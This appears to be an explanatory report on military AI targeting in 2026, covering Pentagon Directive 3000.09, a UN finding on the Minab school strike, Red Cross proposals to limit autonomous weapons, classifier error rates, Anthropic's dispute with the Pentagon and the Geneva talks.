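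American developers often know of a risk but have no plan to track it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still make those plans.

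American policy explicitly allows an error rate above zero. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, directs developers to minimize failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It doesn't give a number for acceptable levels, but it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

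### The UN mission's finding on Minab

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission applied these rules to the American strike on the school in Minab. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, Time).

The mission did not accept that this was an honest mistake. It found that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. The mission said American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but did not sufficiently verify it or confirm that the building was still a military objective. Press accounts put more weight on an outdated database entry, and both explanations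 could be true.

Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* adds that the mission inferred from the repeated hits that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile, but forces would also have aimed at the building if they believed it belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. The case for a war crime therefore depends mainly on recklessness. To support a finding of recklessness, the mission cited statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth that dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. These general statements are weaker evidence than a record of what the planners of this strike knew, and the Pentagon has not released such a record.

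International courts have also disagreed about recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but lawyers dispute whether it is enough under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The UN mission is not a court and can't convict anyone.

The United States has not accepted the finding. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Trump had said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. Denying intent doesn't answer a charge of recklessness, which requires only that someone knew of the risk and went ahead.

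The mission's reasoning could apply to a misclassification, although Minab is not known to have been one. If commanders know that their software often fails in snow, and they attack in snow without checking the target again when they could have, they will struggle to call the result an honest mistake.

### Limits on targets, places and times

An army can also reduce errors by restricting where and how it uses a weapon, without making the classifier more accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed such limits since 2021. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the committee wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It has suggested allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, allowing the weapons only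 where there are no civilians, and limiting how long, how widely and how often they can attack.

The Red Cross has described the problem with "unpredictable" weapons as effects that users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, so a classifier with a well-measured error rate in a narrow setting might be acceptable even if nobody can foresee its individual errors. A definition that covered every weapon whose individual errors nobody can foresee would rule out any learned classifier.

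The proposed limits differ in how well they protect the passengers of a bus that the software labels "launcher":

| Limit | Effect on the mislabeled bus |
|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | None, because launchers are military by nature |
| Never attack people | None, because the weapon aims at the vehicle |
| Operate only where there is no civilian traffic | The weapon never encounters the bus |
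| Stop after ten minutes | The weapon encounters fewer buses |

A limit on target types restricts which labels can lead to an attack. If the limit excludes people, it prevents an attack on a farmer whose shovel looks like a rifle, and the software doesn't have to judge whether a person is a fighter. Limits on place and time change what the sensor encounters, so they can protect people from errors that nobody has thought of.

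To see how this shortens the long tail, suppose a gun defending a warship at sea can fire only at objects that approach over open water at more than 200 meters per second. No bus can meet that condition, whatever is on its roof or windows, and neither can a tractor or a fishing boat. If only 20 kinds of object ever meet it, all equally common, then 200 random training examples leave an expected missing mass of (1 − 1/20)²⁰⁰, or about one in 29,000. In the earlier example of images from an open setting, a million training images still left a missing mass of one in 250.

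In practice, however, the kinds won't be equally common. A friendly jet with a broken transponder may account for one in 10,000 approaches, in which case a set of 200 training examples would have a 98% chance of containing none. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was also defending a fixed position against fast objects in the air. Such a narrow setting keeps buses out, but the crew still has to recognize friendly aircraft returning to base.

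Limits also make a weapon less useful. An enemy that moves its launchers in delivery trucks would be safe from a weapon that attacks only vehicles of military design. An area without civilians can fill with refugees within hours, so a limit on where the weapon may attack needs a short time limit or someone watching the area.

### US policy in late 2026

Directive 3000.09 contains limits of this kind but lets commanders choose them. An autonomous weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. The directive bans no particular type of weapon. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-picture experiments, headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the revised version came out. He told Breaking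 Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change" from the 2012 version.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially after approval. The directive exempts some narrow uses from this review, including the supervised defense of crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

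Whether a weapon needs senior review depends partly on whether the directive counts it as autonomous. If a pilot picks one truck and the drone steers itself into it, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the drone searches for any launcher of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the operator has selected a type of target rather than a specific target or group. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating these definitions rather than replacing them.

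The directive covers only weapons, which seems to leave out software that only recommends targets. Such software can still shape the decision. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional commission that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge the recommendation.

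In its newer targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not published, the Pentagon expects more autonomy. According to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, the doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

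A Pentagon official replied, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, which concerns future practice, because the official described only present practice and gave no assurance about later weapons.

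On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned about a hasty revision, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

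The deadline was 3 September. On 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the current rule, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced an update since. It may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Congress could make part of the directive harder to change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase about appropriate human judgment into its draft of the 2027 defense bill. As law, the phrase would bind the Pentagon even if the directive changed, though "appropriate" would be no clearer. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command that should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare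 Command*.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The question of how reliable AI must be for use in weapons led to an open dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

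The sentence begins with "today", and the statement allows that the systems could become more reliable. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. He supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. Separately, he objected that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, and better accuracy alone would not provide these.

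Amodei gave no error rates, so the statement is a developer's judgment rather than a measurement. It also concerns large general-purpose models, not the small classifiers some weapons already carry, and newer models have come out since.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon answered that it would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use". It threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use a law on defense production to force the company to remove its restrictions. It later applied the label, which a federal appeals court upheld in September, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Trump's June memorandum went further and, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses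 their products.

The law sets no maximum error rate for a classifier, so "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon to decide how many errors are acceptable. The Pentagon can argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights, and Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But a supplier that knows its product's weaknesses may have good reason to set a stricter limit, especially if the public can't see the test results.

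### The Geneva talks

An international agreement could set common limits, but countries have not agreed to negotiate a binding one. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding.

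According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference did not agree to start treaty negotiations immediately, and pointed to an October UN committee resolution in which 163 countries called for negotiations on an instrument.

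The experts can build on elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block the result.
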